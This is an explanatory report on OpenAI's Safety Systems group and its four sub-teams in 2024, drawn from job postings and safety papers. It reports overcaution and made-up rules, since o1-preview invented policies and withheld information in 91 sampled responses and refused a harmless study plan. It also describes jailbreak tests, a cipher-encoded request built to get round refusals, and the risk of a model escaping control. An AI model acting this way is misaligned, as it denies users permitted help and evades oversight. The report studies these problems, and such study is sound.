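# The four sub-teams of OpenAI's Safety Systems group in 2024

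## What was OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and what records of its structure survive?

Safety Systems is the group at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responsible for making the company's models safe to deploy. OpenAI has named four units inside the group in its job postings: Safety Engineering, Model Safety Research, Safety Reasoning Research and Human-AI Interaction. Most of what outsiders can learn about this structure comes from those postings, many of which survive only as copies on job boards. Three of the four names appear in postings from March 2024, but the fourth, Safety Engineering, is harder to date.

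### How the group arose

OpenAI had a Safety Systems group by August 2023. That month its head, Lilian Weng, was promoting the use of GPT-4 to moderate online content, according to The Verge's *OpenAI wants GPT-4 to solve the content moderation dilemma*. Weng said she wanted more people to run their trust and safety work this way.

"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for the work of keeping abuse and harmful content off a product. Dave Willner, who had earlier led similar teams at Facebook and Airbnb, led OpenAI's trust and safety team for a year and a half before moving to an advisory role in July 2023, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*. OpenAI spent months looking for a successor. In December 2023, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*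 that the company appeared to have dropped the search, without announcing it, in the weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive that November. They described the team's mandate as preventing OpenAI's models, and products built on them, from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content.

The Verge summarised the report in a brief item, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups*. It reported that OpenAI was replacing the trust and safety team with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

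The word "creating" in that headline is misleading because OpenAI had launched Superalignment in July and Weng had her title by August. Aleksander Madry was also already head of Preparedness when he wrote to a US Senate forum on December 6, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). Trust and safety continued as a function, too. OpenAI's March 2024 job posting, *Research Scientist, Model Safety*, still lists "T&S" among the teams the new hire would coordinate with. OpenAI probably stopped looking for one person to run trust and safety and divided the responsibility among teams it already had.

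### Three teams and the line between them

Aleksander Madry gave the plainest account of who did what in a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. He described safety as a spectrum. At one end he put bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, which he assigned to Safety Systems. This is usually called misuse, meaning harm that comes from a person using a model for a bad purpose. At the other end he put "bad AIs doing bad things to people", which was the concern of Superalignment. This is misalignment, where a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. Preparedness took what was left: the bad things that people could do with AI in general, how those change over time, and how to contain them.

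Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, focused furthest into the future. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes its job as ensuring that hypothetical systems more capable than humans would hold to values that benefit humans. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after founding it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024).

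Preparedness dealt with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. OpenAI announced the team in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, and gave it four kinds of risk to track:

- individualized persuasion
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model that can copy itself and keep itself running

In December, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023) set out the Preparedness team's method for rating each kind of risk on a scale from low to critical. The team would score a model twice, once without safety measures and once with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safety measures was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The team would report its findings to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company.

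Safety Systems has a small place in that document, where OpenAI named it as one of the teams that Preparedness would call on when collecting recommended mitigations and whose input would inform the scores. This implies that OpenAI separated measuring a danger from reducing it, and that Safety Systems mostly worked on reducing it.

The framework also doesn't quite fit Madry's spectrum. He had given Preparedness the problem of bad people, but one of the framework's four risks was model autonomy. OpenAI included it partly as a form of misuse, because an autonomous model lets someone run abuse at scale, and partly because a model needs autonomy to escape its developer's control. The second reason belongs at Superalignment's end of the spectrum.

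Journalists who covered the Preparedness Framework described the scope of Safety Systems differently. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* assigns current models to Safety Systems, foundation models to Preparedness, and superintelligent models to Superalignment. McKay's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* limits the group's job to the misuse of current models. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the group as focused on risks that arise after deployment, such as those involving user privacy and false information.

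OpenAI's own postings fit the first of these best. The March 2024 posting required the researcher to put new methods into OpenAI's "core model training", so some of the group's work came before deployment. The work also covered more than misuse. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* posting from the same month gave health questions as an example, and most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no bad purpose. Safety Systems was concerned with how current models behave toward everyone, including abusers.

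### The general remit, the four units and the leadership

OpenAI opened its Safety Systems postings with a stock paragraph that described the group, in almost the same words each time, as "at the forefront of OpenAI's mission to build and deploy safe AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the Model Safety posting, OpenAI added more concretely that the group does "various safety work to ensure our best models can be safely deployed".

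An undated copy of OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Model Safety*, on the job board of the investor Omega Venture Partners, lists the group's work as detecting abuse and training, evaluating and red-teaming models. Its stated aims are to reduce unwanted uses and keep model behaviour within OpenAI's safety standard and the law. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering*, also undated, gives the group's purpose as the "safety, robustness, and reliability" of models and their deployment. It describes the group as building on years of "practical alignment work and applied safety efforts", which suggests that OpenAI saw it as a continuation of earlier work.

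Within this remit, OpenAI gave the units the following jobs:

- Model Safety Research was to find ways of making models behave safely and withstand attack, without making them less helpful.
- Safety Reasoning Research was to improve models' reasoning about safety and values, and to improve the models that detect abuse, as set out in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Safety Reasoning*.
- Human-AI Interaction was to write the rules for how a model should behave.
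- Safety Engineering builds internal software for the other Safety Systems teams, going by a posting from 2026, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*.

Weng led the group in the first half of 2024. The best source is OpenAI's announcement of May 28, 2024, *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee*, which lists her as Head of Safety Systems and Madry as Head of Preparedness. OpenAI reassigned Madry in July, and Weng took over Preparedness, according to Rafieyan's October 2024 Business Insider profile, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*. By April 2025 the group had a new head, Johannes Heidecke, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's contributor page, *Johannes Heidecke* (2025).

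### Terms used in the postings

OpenAI wrote its postings for specialists and didn't explain most of the terms in them. To see how the terms connect, suppose someone asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous.

A model policy is a set of written rules for how a model should respond to different kinds of requests, as distinct from rules about what users may do. For the painkiller question, the policy determines whether the model should answer, answer with a warning, or decline. In the Human-AI Interaction job posting, OpenAI asked for policies that are "objective and defensible" and listed "What does unsafe mean?" among the questions the new hire would have to answer.

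A taxonomy is an ordered set of content categories that people and models use to label examples. It might separate a general question about doses from a message in which the writer mentions wanting to die. The categories have to be clear enough for different labellers to reach the same answer, so OpenAI wanted taxonomies that lay people, researchers and AI models could all use.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that its behaviour shifts toward them. It is one of the main ways a written policy affects what a model does.

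A moderation model is a separate model that classifies text or images as allowed or disallowed under a policy. In the painkiller example, it would read the question or the chatbot's reply and flag any violation, rather than answer the question. OpenAI offered such a classifier to outside developers as the "moderation endpoint", and explained in the Safety Reasoning posting that developers could use it to find and block prohibited content. OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI safety update*, reported also using GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to develop content policies and make moderation decisions. According to The Verge, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could cut the cycle of drafting a policy, labelling examples and revising the draft from weeks or months to hours.

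A model over-refuses when it refuses a request that its policy allows. For example, a chatbot over-refuses if it will not tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a drug even though its policy permits the answer. Stricter training against harmful replies tends to produce more of these errors.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. According to OpenAI's update, more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks this way before its release in May 2024. OpenAI then built tests from the weaknesses they found in early versions of the model and ran those tests on later versions.

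### What survives as evidence

The Safety Systems group had its own page in the safety section of OpenAI's website. A later job posting for OpenAI's Model Policy team linked to that page from the words "Safety Systems", so it served as the group's public description. The address now leads to *Research and releases*, a list of 56 research posts and announcements that mentions none of the four units. No dated copy of the page from 2024 that lists the four together has surfaced, so the descriptions of each unit's remit rely on postings.

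A job posting is good evidence of what OpenAI told applicants a unit was for, and that it wanted to hire for that unit at the time. It implies that the unit existed, or at least that OpenAI was setting it up. It is not evidence of how many people worked there, how much computing power they had, or whether they carried out the advertised projects. Companies also reuse old text, so a posting can describe an arrangement that no longer exists.

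The record is fairly solid for three of the units. The job board Rise has full, dated copies of their postings: Safety Reasoning Research (March 3, 2024), Model Safety Research (March 8) and Human-AI Interaction (March 22). The dates are Rise's, and OpenAI may have published the text earlier. The Safety Reasoning date has some support from the posting's wording, "As we venture into 2024." A second copy of the Model Safety Research posting on another board, OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Safety*, has the same description of the unit, so a copying error by either board is unlikely.

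The Omega copy of the Model Safety posting has the same job title and many of the same duties as the Rise copy, but OpenAI named no sub-team in it. If it is older, OpenAI began to advertise the units separately before March 2024. But the Omega copy is undated, so it could equally be a generic version that OpenAI used alongside the Rise copy.

Safety Engineering is the least documented of the four sub-teams. The clearest description, in OpenAI's job posting, dates from 2026 and refers to mental health and the protection of vulnerable users, so it may reflect the concerns of that year more than those of 2024. The copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering* on the job board of the investor Khosla Ventures is undated and marked as closed to applications.

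A similar title can also mislead. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety* job involved building systems against abuse and harmful content, but the careers site Taro lists it under the company's Applied AI team, outside Safety Systems. In the full advertisement, OpenAI spoke of building out its "trust and safety capabilities". The advertisement shares a distinctive opening line with the Khosla copy, so OpenAI probably adapted one from the other. Safety engineers may have moved from Applied AI into Safety Systems, but a recruiter may just as well have reused a paragraph. Until a copy from 2024 turns up, Safety Engineering's place among the four units that year is an inference.

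## What were the two research units asked to do?

OpenAI asked Model Safety Research to change how its deployed models behave. It asked Safety Reasoning Research to improve a model's judgement of what is safe, and to use that judgement in moderation and training. For the question about a dangerous painkiller dose, Model Safety Research would work on the chatbot, so that it follows the policy even when someone tries to trick it. Safety Reasoning Research would work on a model's ability to detect whether the question, or a particular answer to it, breaks the policy. OpenAI never described the division this way, but it follows from the duties in the two postings, which overlap in places.

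### Model Safety Research

In its spring 2024 posting, OpenAI looked for a senior researcher with at least four years' experience in AI safety to set research directions and run projects. The methods it listed included adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

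OpenAI listed four problems for the unit but didn't explain any of them. It repeated the list word for word in a 2026 job posting, *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*. The tests in the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), published in December 2024, give some idea of what each problem involves, though OpenAI didn't connect those tests to the unit.

Enforcing "nuanced safety policies" without losing helpfulness or capabilities is hard because allowed and forbidden requests often look alike. One of OpenAI's test prompts asks for a Spanish translation of "How do I build a bomb?", and another asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to react to the words "bomb" and "kill" will wrongly refuse both.

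Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests on sensitive topics, of which its policy forbids 100 and allows 900. After light safety training, it answers 10 of the forbidden requests and refuses 9 of the allowed ones. Heavier training cuts the unsafe answers to 2 but raises refusals of allowed requests to 90. Whether preventing 8 unsafe answers justifies 81 more needless refusals depends on how harmful the answers are. Preventing 8 working bomb designs matters much more than preventing 8 crude jokes. A chatbot that refuses all 1,000 requests has a perfect safety score but is useless. Training that changes when a model refuses can also make it worse at unrelated tasks.

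Robustness to adversaries is hard because attackers can look for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) after a developer has trained a model against the known ones. An attacker also needs only one that works, so one of OpenAI's tests scored models against just the most effective 10% of known techniques for each prompt. In another test, OpenAI told the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, and a simulated student tried to trick it. With the instruction in the system message, which has the highest priority, GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time and o1 95% of the time. But o1 did worse than GPT-4o at protecting a secret phrase when the trick came in a developer's message (70% against 82%), so progress against one attack doesn't reliably carry over to similar ones.

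The posting is vaguest about "privacy and security risks". One likely example is that language models can memorise parts of their training text, including personal details. It is hard to separate a model's ability to recall public facts from its ability to repeat private ones. OpenAI filtered personal information out of o1's training data and tested whether the model would refuse to recite training text. It refused nearly every time. A related security test gave each model a password to protect. GPT-4o kept it from users in 85% of attempts and o1 in all of them.

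Models are hard to trust in safety-critical domains such as medicine because their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones, and the person asking often can't tell them apart. On about 4,000 short factual questions, o1 still made up answers at a rate of 44%, down from 61% for GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests didn't cover fields such as chemistry. It also tested for bias by varying the age, race and gender of patients in questions about who should get priority for a kidney transplant. o1 showed less bias than GPT-4o in one version of that test and more in the other.

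### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) addresses the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Everyone who wrote it, including Lilian Weng, worked at OpenAI, but the paper doesn't credit a unit.

They started from the view that human feedback is a clumsy way to teach a detailed policy. When they asked people to rank answers about self-harm, some preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. A more serious problem was that the first model they trained on human safety labels refused every allowed request in their test set. Only a third of the training examples for allowed requests had included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This happened even though safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

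Rule Based Rewards puts the policy into the reward more directly. The researchers wrote a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigned each type of request to one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or a full answer. They then broke each ideal response into propositions, meaning statements that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acting as grader estimates how likely each proposition is to be true of a given answer. The total reward for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* is

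R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a number taken from the grader's estimates, and each wᵢ is that number's weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They adjusted the weights until better answers scored higher than worse ones, with a penalty whenever the gap was less than 1. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

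The researchers then compared three large models, with members of the team judging the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Allowed requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

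Compared with human labels, the new method lowered safety by 2.7 points and raised helpfulness by 12.3 points. Scores on four general capability tests stayed within 1.5 points of the helpfulness-only model's.

The F1 score is a somewhat questionable headline result for Mu and colleagues to have used. It is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. The helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, has a higher F1 score than the model trained on human safety labels. This is partly because the policy allowed 283 of the 353 test prompts, which gave the models few chances to say anything unsafe. A developer that cared mainly about preventing unsafe answers would still have chosen the human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the model trained on those labels avoided unsafe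 content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained with Rule Based Rewards and 69% for the helpfulness-only model.

The method also needs a strong grader. The smallest grader judged propositions correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. The method suits behaviour that can be broken down into easily checked statements, so it works much better for polite refusals than for good essays.

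*Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says OpenAI had used the method since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Research on this problem was therefore under way before the earliest dated posting for Model Safety Research, so OpenAI was probably recruiting for an existing line of work.

### Safety Reasoning Research

OpenAI placed this unit "at the intersection of short-term pragmatic projects and long-term fundamental research". The short-term projects were mostly about moderation, and the long-term research was about getting models to reason well about safety and values. The research supports moderation because a model that understands a policy better can enforce it better. For this job, OpenAI treated expertise in AI safety as a strong advantage and wanted at least five years of research engineering, which suggests the person hired would spend much of their time building systems.

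The most open-ended task was to improve models' reasoning about "human values, morals, ethics, and cultural norms". Whether a joke is hateful can depend on who tells it, to whom and in which country, and reasonable people will disagree, so there is no set of agreed answers to train models on. OpenAI mentioned "policy development using democratic input" as one possible project, which would at least replace the researchers' own views with those of a wider public.

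Refining moderation models meant getting them to detect both known and new kinds of abuse in images as well as text. Judging an image and text together is harder than judging each alone, because a harmless photo and a harmless caption can be abusive when combined.

Much of the remaining work was on supplying training data. In automated labelling, a model assigns the policy categories that human labellers would otherwise assign. Active learning selects the examples that people should label. If a service handles a million messages and its labellers can read 1,000, a random sample will be almost entirely harmless and add little to the moderation model's training. Labellers usually do better to read messages that the model scores near 50%, where its predictions are least certain. OpenAI also asked for routines to check calibration, meaning that about 80% of the messages a model rates as 80% likely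 to break the rules should break them. Test data also needed regular replacement because abusers change their methods.

Safety reward models apply this judgement during training, scoring a chatbot's answers against the policy much as the grader does in Rule Based Rewards. This is the clearest overlap with Model Safety Research, because more accurate scoring produces a better-behaved chatbot. The red-teaming duty was narrower than the term suggests, because OpenAI wanted a process for attacking its "harm prevention systems", which would include the moderation models.

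The only "critical societal challenge" OpenAI named in the posting was election misinformation. Woo and Palazzolo had reported growing worry about it in December 2023, ahead of a year of major elections. The job board Rise dates one copy of the posting, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safety Reasoning*, to December 23, 2024, about seven weeks after the US presidential election. That copy still mentions election misinformation and includes the phrase "As we venture into 2024". OpenAI had changed the job title but not the unit's description, so this copy is weak evidence that election work was continuing.

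### Deliberative Alignment

Three days before that date, OpenAI published a method that closely matches the unit's aim of getting models to reason about safety. Melody Guan and colleagues described it in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), again without crediting a unit. They argued that earlier safety training was flawed because models had to answer at once and had to infer the rules from labelled examples instead of reading them.

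The method applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before answering. It has four stages:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Show it sensitive requests together with the relevant policy text, and record its reasoning and answers. A judge model that also has the policy filters out poor examples.
3. Delete the policy text from the recorded prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model must now recall the policy from memory.
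4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning further, with the judge model scoring the results.

Nobody has to write or label an answer. Guan and colleagues considered this important because fewer people will be qualified to label answers as models become more capable.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". Constitutional AI is a method from Anthropic, a rival company, in which a model judges answers against written principles. According to OpenAI, the two methods differ because Constitutional AI uses the principles only to produce training labels, so the model being trained never learns their text. The same is true of Rule Based Rewards, where the policy affects the score and the chatbot is trained on the score without being shown the policy.

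OpenAI's main example was a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. The user wanted a payment method that the police couldn't trace for a pornographic website, and told the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decoded the text in its chain of thought, where it also identified the trick and went through the policy on helping with wrongdoing. It then refused.

OpenAI used the method on o1 and published the model's test results in its system card. On a set of difficult forbidden requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, it avoided needless refusals 94% of the time, up from 92.4%. The largest change was for requests that combined text and images, where the share of harmless requests accepted doubled from 48% to 96%, while the share of safe outputs fell from 99% to 96%.

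These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the method, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. Guan and colleagues also ran experiments that left out parts of the process, and concluded that fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning.

A model that recalls rules from memory can also invent rules, and better reasoning about rules may not prevent the over-refusals that result. When OpenAI checked 102,443 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, for signs of deception, it found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. That is less than 0.1% of responses, though the rate may differ in real use because OpenAI used synthetic prompts. In a similar case, o1 refused to help someone write a study plan for a university application because it concluded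 that this counted as academic cheating.

Deliberative Alignment also makes the two units' jobs hard to separate, because it improves the deployed chatbot's judgement by having it reason about policy before it answers. Improving a model's judgement was Safety Reasoning Research's job, and the deployed chatbot's behaviour was Model Safety Research's.

OpenAI didn't release everything that others would need to repeat the work. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier studies provided no concrete policies or datasets. It sets out its own policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

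### What OpenAI has reported since

In August 2025, OpenAI moved away from having its models either answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why, using two requests for the same technical details about remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model, trained with Deliberative Alignment, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent rather than on how dangerous the answer would be.

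Their replacement, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, mostly keeps the fine-tuning stage of Deliberative Alignment but changes the reward. One model scores an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1, and general advice that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.6. Multiplying the scores prevents a very helpful answer from making up for being unsafe, which was possible in principle with Rule Based Rewards because it added its scores.

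Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training, a control that the o1 figures lack. Outside reviewers rated 90% of answers safe for the model with the new training, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. When they compared pairs of answers, they found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old one in 30%. The new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests, although the researchers thought these extra failures were probably less severe.

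OpenAI has continued to publish on the other tasks in the Safety Reasoning posting. Its 2026 research list includes automated red-teaming for policies that depend on context, and classifiers that use a model's internal activity to interrupt violations as they happen. It also includes LASER, a method for finding the conversations most worth evaluating, which addresses much the same problem as active learning.

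## What did Human-AI Interaction and Safety Engineering do, and how did work pass between the units?

Human-AI Interaction wrote the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, and Safety Engineering built the software that put safety measures into products. OpenAI described the rule-writing job in some detail in March 2024. Most of the detail about Safety Engineering comes from postings that are undated or from 2025 and 2026, so it is a less reliable guide to the unit's work in 2024.

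### Human-AI Interaction

The unit's name is misleading. Human-AI interaction usually means the study of how people use AI systems, including the design of screens and controls, but OpenAI mentioned none of this in its March 2024 posting for a Model Policy Manager in the unit. OpenAI later called the unit Model Policy, which suits it better.

OpenAI summed up the unit's approach as "We co-design policy with models and for models." Writing policy for models differs from writing it for people because a human moderator who finds a gap in a rule can use common sense or ask a colleague, while a model may repeat the same misreading in every similar conversation. Designing policy with models presumably meant using a model to find such gaps before the rule took effect.

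The unit's taxonomies were for data collection campaigns, which gather examples for training, and for zero-shot classifiers. A zero-shot classifier sorts text using only a written description of each category, without labelled examples, so nothing else in the process corrects a vague description.

OpenAI also wanted the policy manager to lead the company-wide prioritisation of safety work for new model launches, including "technical and business trade-offs". For example, tests three weeks before a launch might show that the model gives poor medical advice and also refuses harmless questions about sexual health, when there is time to fix only one problem. Choosing which to fix would be a lot of influence for someone whose main job is writing rules, although "lead" may have meant running the discussion rather than making the decision.

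For this job OpenAI wanted extensive experience in product policy, philosophy, linguistics and moral reasoning, or at least a liking for classification problems. It didn't ask for programming skills. Linguistics is relevant because much of the work is choosing words that different readers will interpret in the same way. OpenAI also wanted people who had enforced content policies and knew the practical difficulties. For example, a rule that lets doctors ask about lethal doses is hard to enforce because a chatbot usually can't check who is a doctor.

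OpenAI placed the policy job inside its research teams and expected it to "directly inform model training", so the role went beyond reviewing finished models.

In a second copy of the posting, dated "Mar 20" with no year, OpenAI offered the chance to be "an early member of the team", dropped "extensive" from the experience it wanted, and added a duty to adapt the taxonomies to new research and user feedback. OpenAI may have been hiring at two levels. If the copy is also from 2024, the unit was probably quite new that spring.

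### Writing a policy with GPT-4

OpenAI had by then published a way of writing policy with a model's help. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), by Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone, sets out the steps:

1. Policy experts write a policy and label a small number of examples according to it. OpenAI called these examples a "golden set".
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
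3. The experts examine the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the policy where its wording is ambiguous.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied with the policy.
5. They turn the policy into classifiers. To handle large amounts of content, they can also use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

In a hypothetical example, a policy bans "information about lethal doses". The experts label the question "How many painkillers can I safely take in a day?" as allowed, but GPT-4 labels it a violation because a safe maximum also shows where the danger begins. The experts didn't intend to ban such questions, so they rewrite the rule to allow advice about safe limits and forbid help with exceeding them. In the next round, GPT-4 labels that question correctly but allows "How far over the limit can I go before I need a hospital?"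 The experts must then decide whether this is a worried patient's question or a dangerous one.

GPT-4 and an expert may disagree because the policy is unclear or because one of them made a mistake. Agreement shows only that they read the policy the same way, and the rule itself may still be bad. If the experts keep revising the policy against the same few examples, the wording may come to fit those examples and fail on new ones.

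GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained human moderators, but well-trained moderators beat it in every area OpenAI tested, often by a small margin, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*. This fits OpenAI's proposal that the model handle the volume while people concentrate on the difficult cases. Weng and her co-authors warned that GPT-4's judgements could carry biases from its training and said people should keep checking them.

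The method was for content policies, which determine what material a platform permits. Human-AI Interaction wrote model policies, which need more than a label of "allowed" or "disallowed". The experts would have to specify what kind of response each request should get, and the model would have to predict the kind they specified. The same cycle of labelling and revising could still work. It is the clearest published example of what OpenAI might have meant by designing policy "with models".

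OpenAI contrasted its method with Constitutional AI, which it described as relying mainly on a model's own judgment of what is safe. But it planned to borrow from Constitutional AI to look for risks that no policy yet covered. A model would use a general description of harm to flag content that might fit, and the findings would lead to new or revised policies. In its March 2024 posting for Safety Reasoning Research, OpenAI asked for people skilled in "novel abuse discovery and policy iteration", which sounds like much the same project.

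### Safety Engineering

The best evidence that Safety Engineering existed in 2024 is OpenAI's job posting *Technical Program Manager, Safety Systems Engineering*, which the job board Rise dates to August 10 of that year. OpenAI called the new hire a "Safety Engineering TPM" but described no team of that name, so the phrase could refer to a type of work rather than a unit.

A technical program manager coordinates engineering projects across several teams. This one would oversee the integration of safety research and mitigations into ChatGPT and the API, the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. The job included incident management, a process for regularly updating safety measures, and planning for computing power. OpenAI also wanted "common safety infrastructure", presumably so each team didn't have to build its own, and someone to rank other teams' infrastructure requests.

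Rise gives the same date for the software engineering job in OpenAI's Applied AI team. By March 17, 2025, Safety Systems had a nearly identical job, *Software Engineer, AI Safety* (2025). In both jobs, the engineer would build systems to counter abuse and harmful content. The Applied AI engineer would also "assist with response to active incidents". In the later listing, OpenAI wanted the engineer to diagnose and fix incidents and address their root causes, and asked for experience running live services that customers use. OpenAI also replaced a line about combating "toxic content" with one about improving models' alignment to human values.

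This makes it more likely that the job moved between departments, and that the shared wording isn't just a recruiter reusing text. It is unclear when the job moved. The Applied AI version's introduction to the team mentions the GPT-3 API, Codex and DALL-E, with more to come "very soon", but not ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. That introduction was therefore badly out of date by August 2024, and the job may have moved well before then.

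OpenAI's undated posting *Applied AI, Engineering Manager* describes a team called Applied Safety, whose projects ranged "from detection to model building to model evaluation". OpenAI used almost the same sentence in an advertisement for the first product manager in Safety Systems, also undated, with "model improvement" in place of "model building". Since the software engineering job seems to have moved from Applied AI to Safety Systems, the group probably inherited some of Applied Safety's work too, or was the same team under a new name. The engineering manager would set the technical direction for monitoring, detection and "system-level" mitigations, which are protections outside the model, such as a filter on its answers.

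Research engineers had a different job, closer to machine learning. Rise dates OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Safety Systems* to April 8, 2025, and another job board has the same text, dated April 23, with "Safety Engineering" in the title. OpenAI wanted these engineers to work on safety at four points in a model's life:

- filtering the data before the model trains on it
- evaluating the model after fine-tuning
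- adding protections when the model goes into a product
- monitoring the model once people are using it

Much of this work was under way in 2024. In its May 2024 safety update, OpenAI said it took safety measures "from pre-training to deployment" and was investing in training-data safety and monitoring. OpenAI didn't say which unit did the work, so the update doesn't establish that it was Safety Engineering.

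The evidence for internal tools is probably later still. A job board dates OpenAI's *Fullstack Engineer, Safety Engineering* (2026) to January 16, 2026. Full-stack engineers build both the screens people use and the systems behind them. In an undated posting for a similar job, OpenAI wrote that the tools would help staff label data, review a model's failures and fix problems faster. It hoped to turn the successful ones into products for outside developers. Policy staff would be among the main users, but it is unknown whether they had anything similar in 2024. There is also no sign that the tools replaced the work against abuse. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, an undated posting on its own site, describes that work in almost the same words as the March 2025 version.

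### A medical question in all four units

The question about a dangerous painkiller dose can illustrate how the four jobs might fit together. The details and order are invented, because OpenAI listed duties in its postings but didn't explain how work passed between units.

Human-AI Interaction would begin by distinguishing the people who might ask: a patient who wants to know the daily limit, a parent who has found a toddler with an open packet, and someone who said earlier in the conversation that life isn't worth living. The policy might call for a plain answer to the patient, an instruction to the parent to get emergency help, and a supportive reply without any quantities to the person in distress. The policy manager would also define what counts as a good answer, for example by deciding whether an answer passes if it gives the patient the correct limit but doesn't mention that some cold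 remedies contain the same drug.

Safety Reasoning Research would test whether a model can tell these people apart, especially when the only warning sign came twenty messages earlier. It would collect more labelled examples and use them to train the moderation model. If the model kept mistaking nurses for people in distress, the researchers would have to work out whether the model was weak or the category was badly worded. If the wording was at fault, they would send the category back to the policy manager.

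Model Safety Research would train the chatbot to follow the policy. OpenAI gave this unit the problems of nuanced policies, adversaries and safety-critical domains, and the painkiller question involves all three. The chatbot has to help the patient, resist a user who pretends to be writing a novel about a poisoning, and give the correct dose. Moderation would be little help with the dose. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, the moderation endpoint checked for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. An answer that mistakenly doubled the safe dose wouldn't fit any of those categories.

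Safety Engineering would put the moderation model into ChatGPT and watch the results. Suppose 100,000 people ask about painkiller doses in one day, 500 of them are at risk of harming themselves, and the model catches 90% of those at risk but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. That makes 450 correct flags and 1,990 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five is correct. If ChatGPT blocks every flagged conversation, almost 2,000 people with ordinary questions get no answer. If it only adds the number of a crisis line, a false alarm does little harm. The engineers can't sensibly choose how sensitive to make the system until the policy manager has decided what ChatGPT should do when a conversation is flagged.

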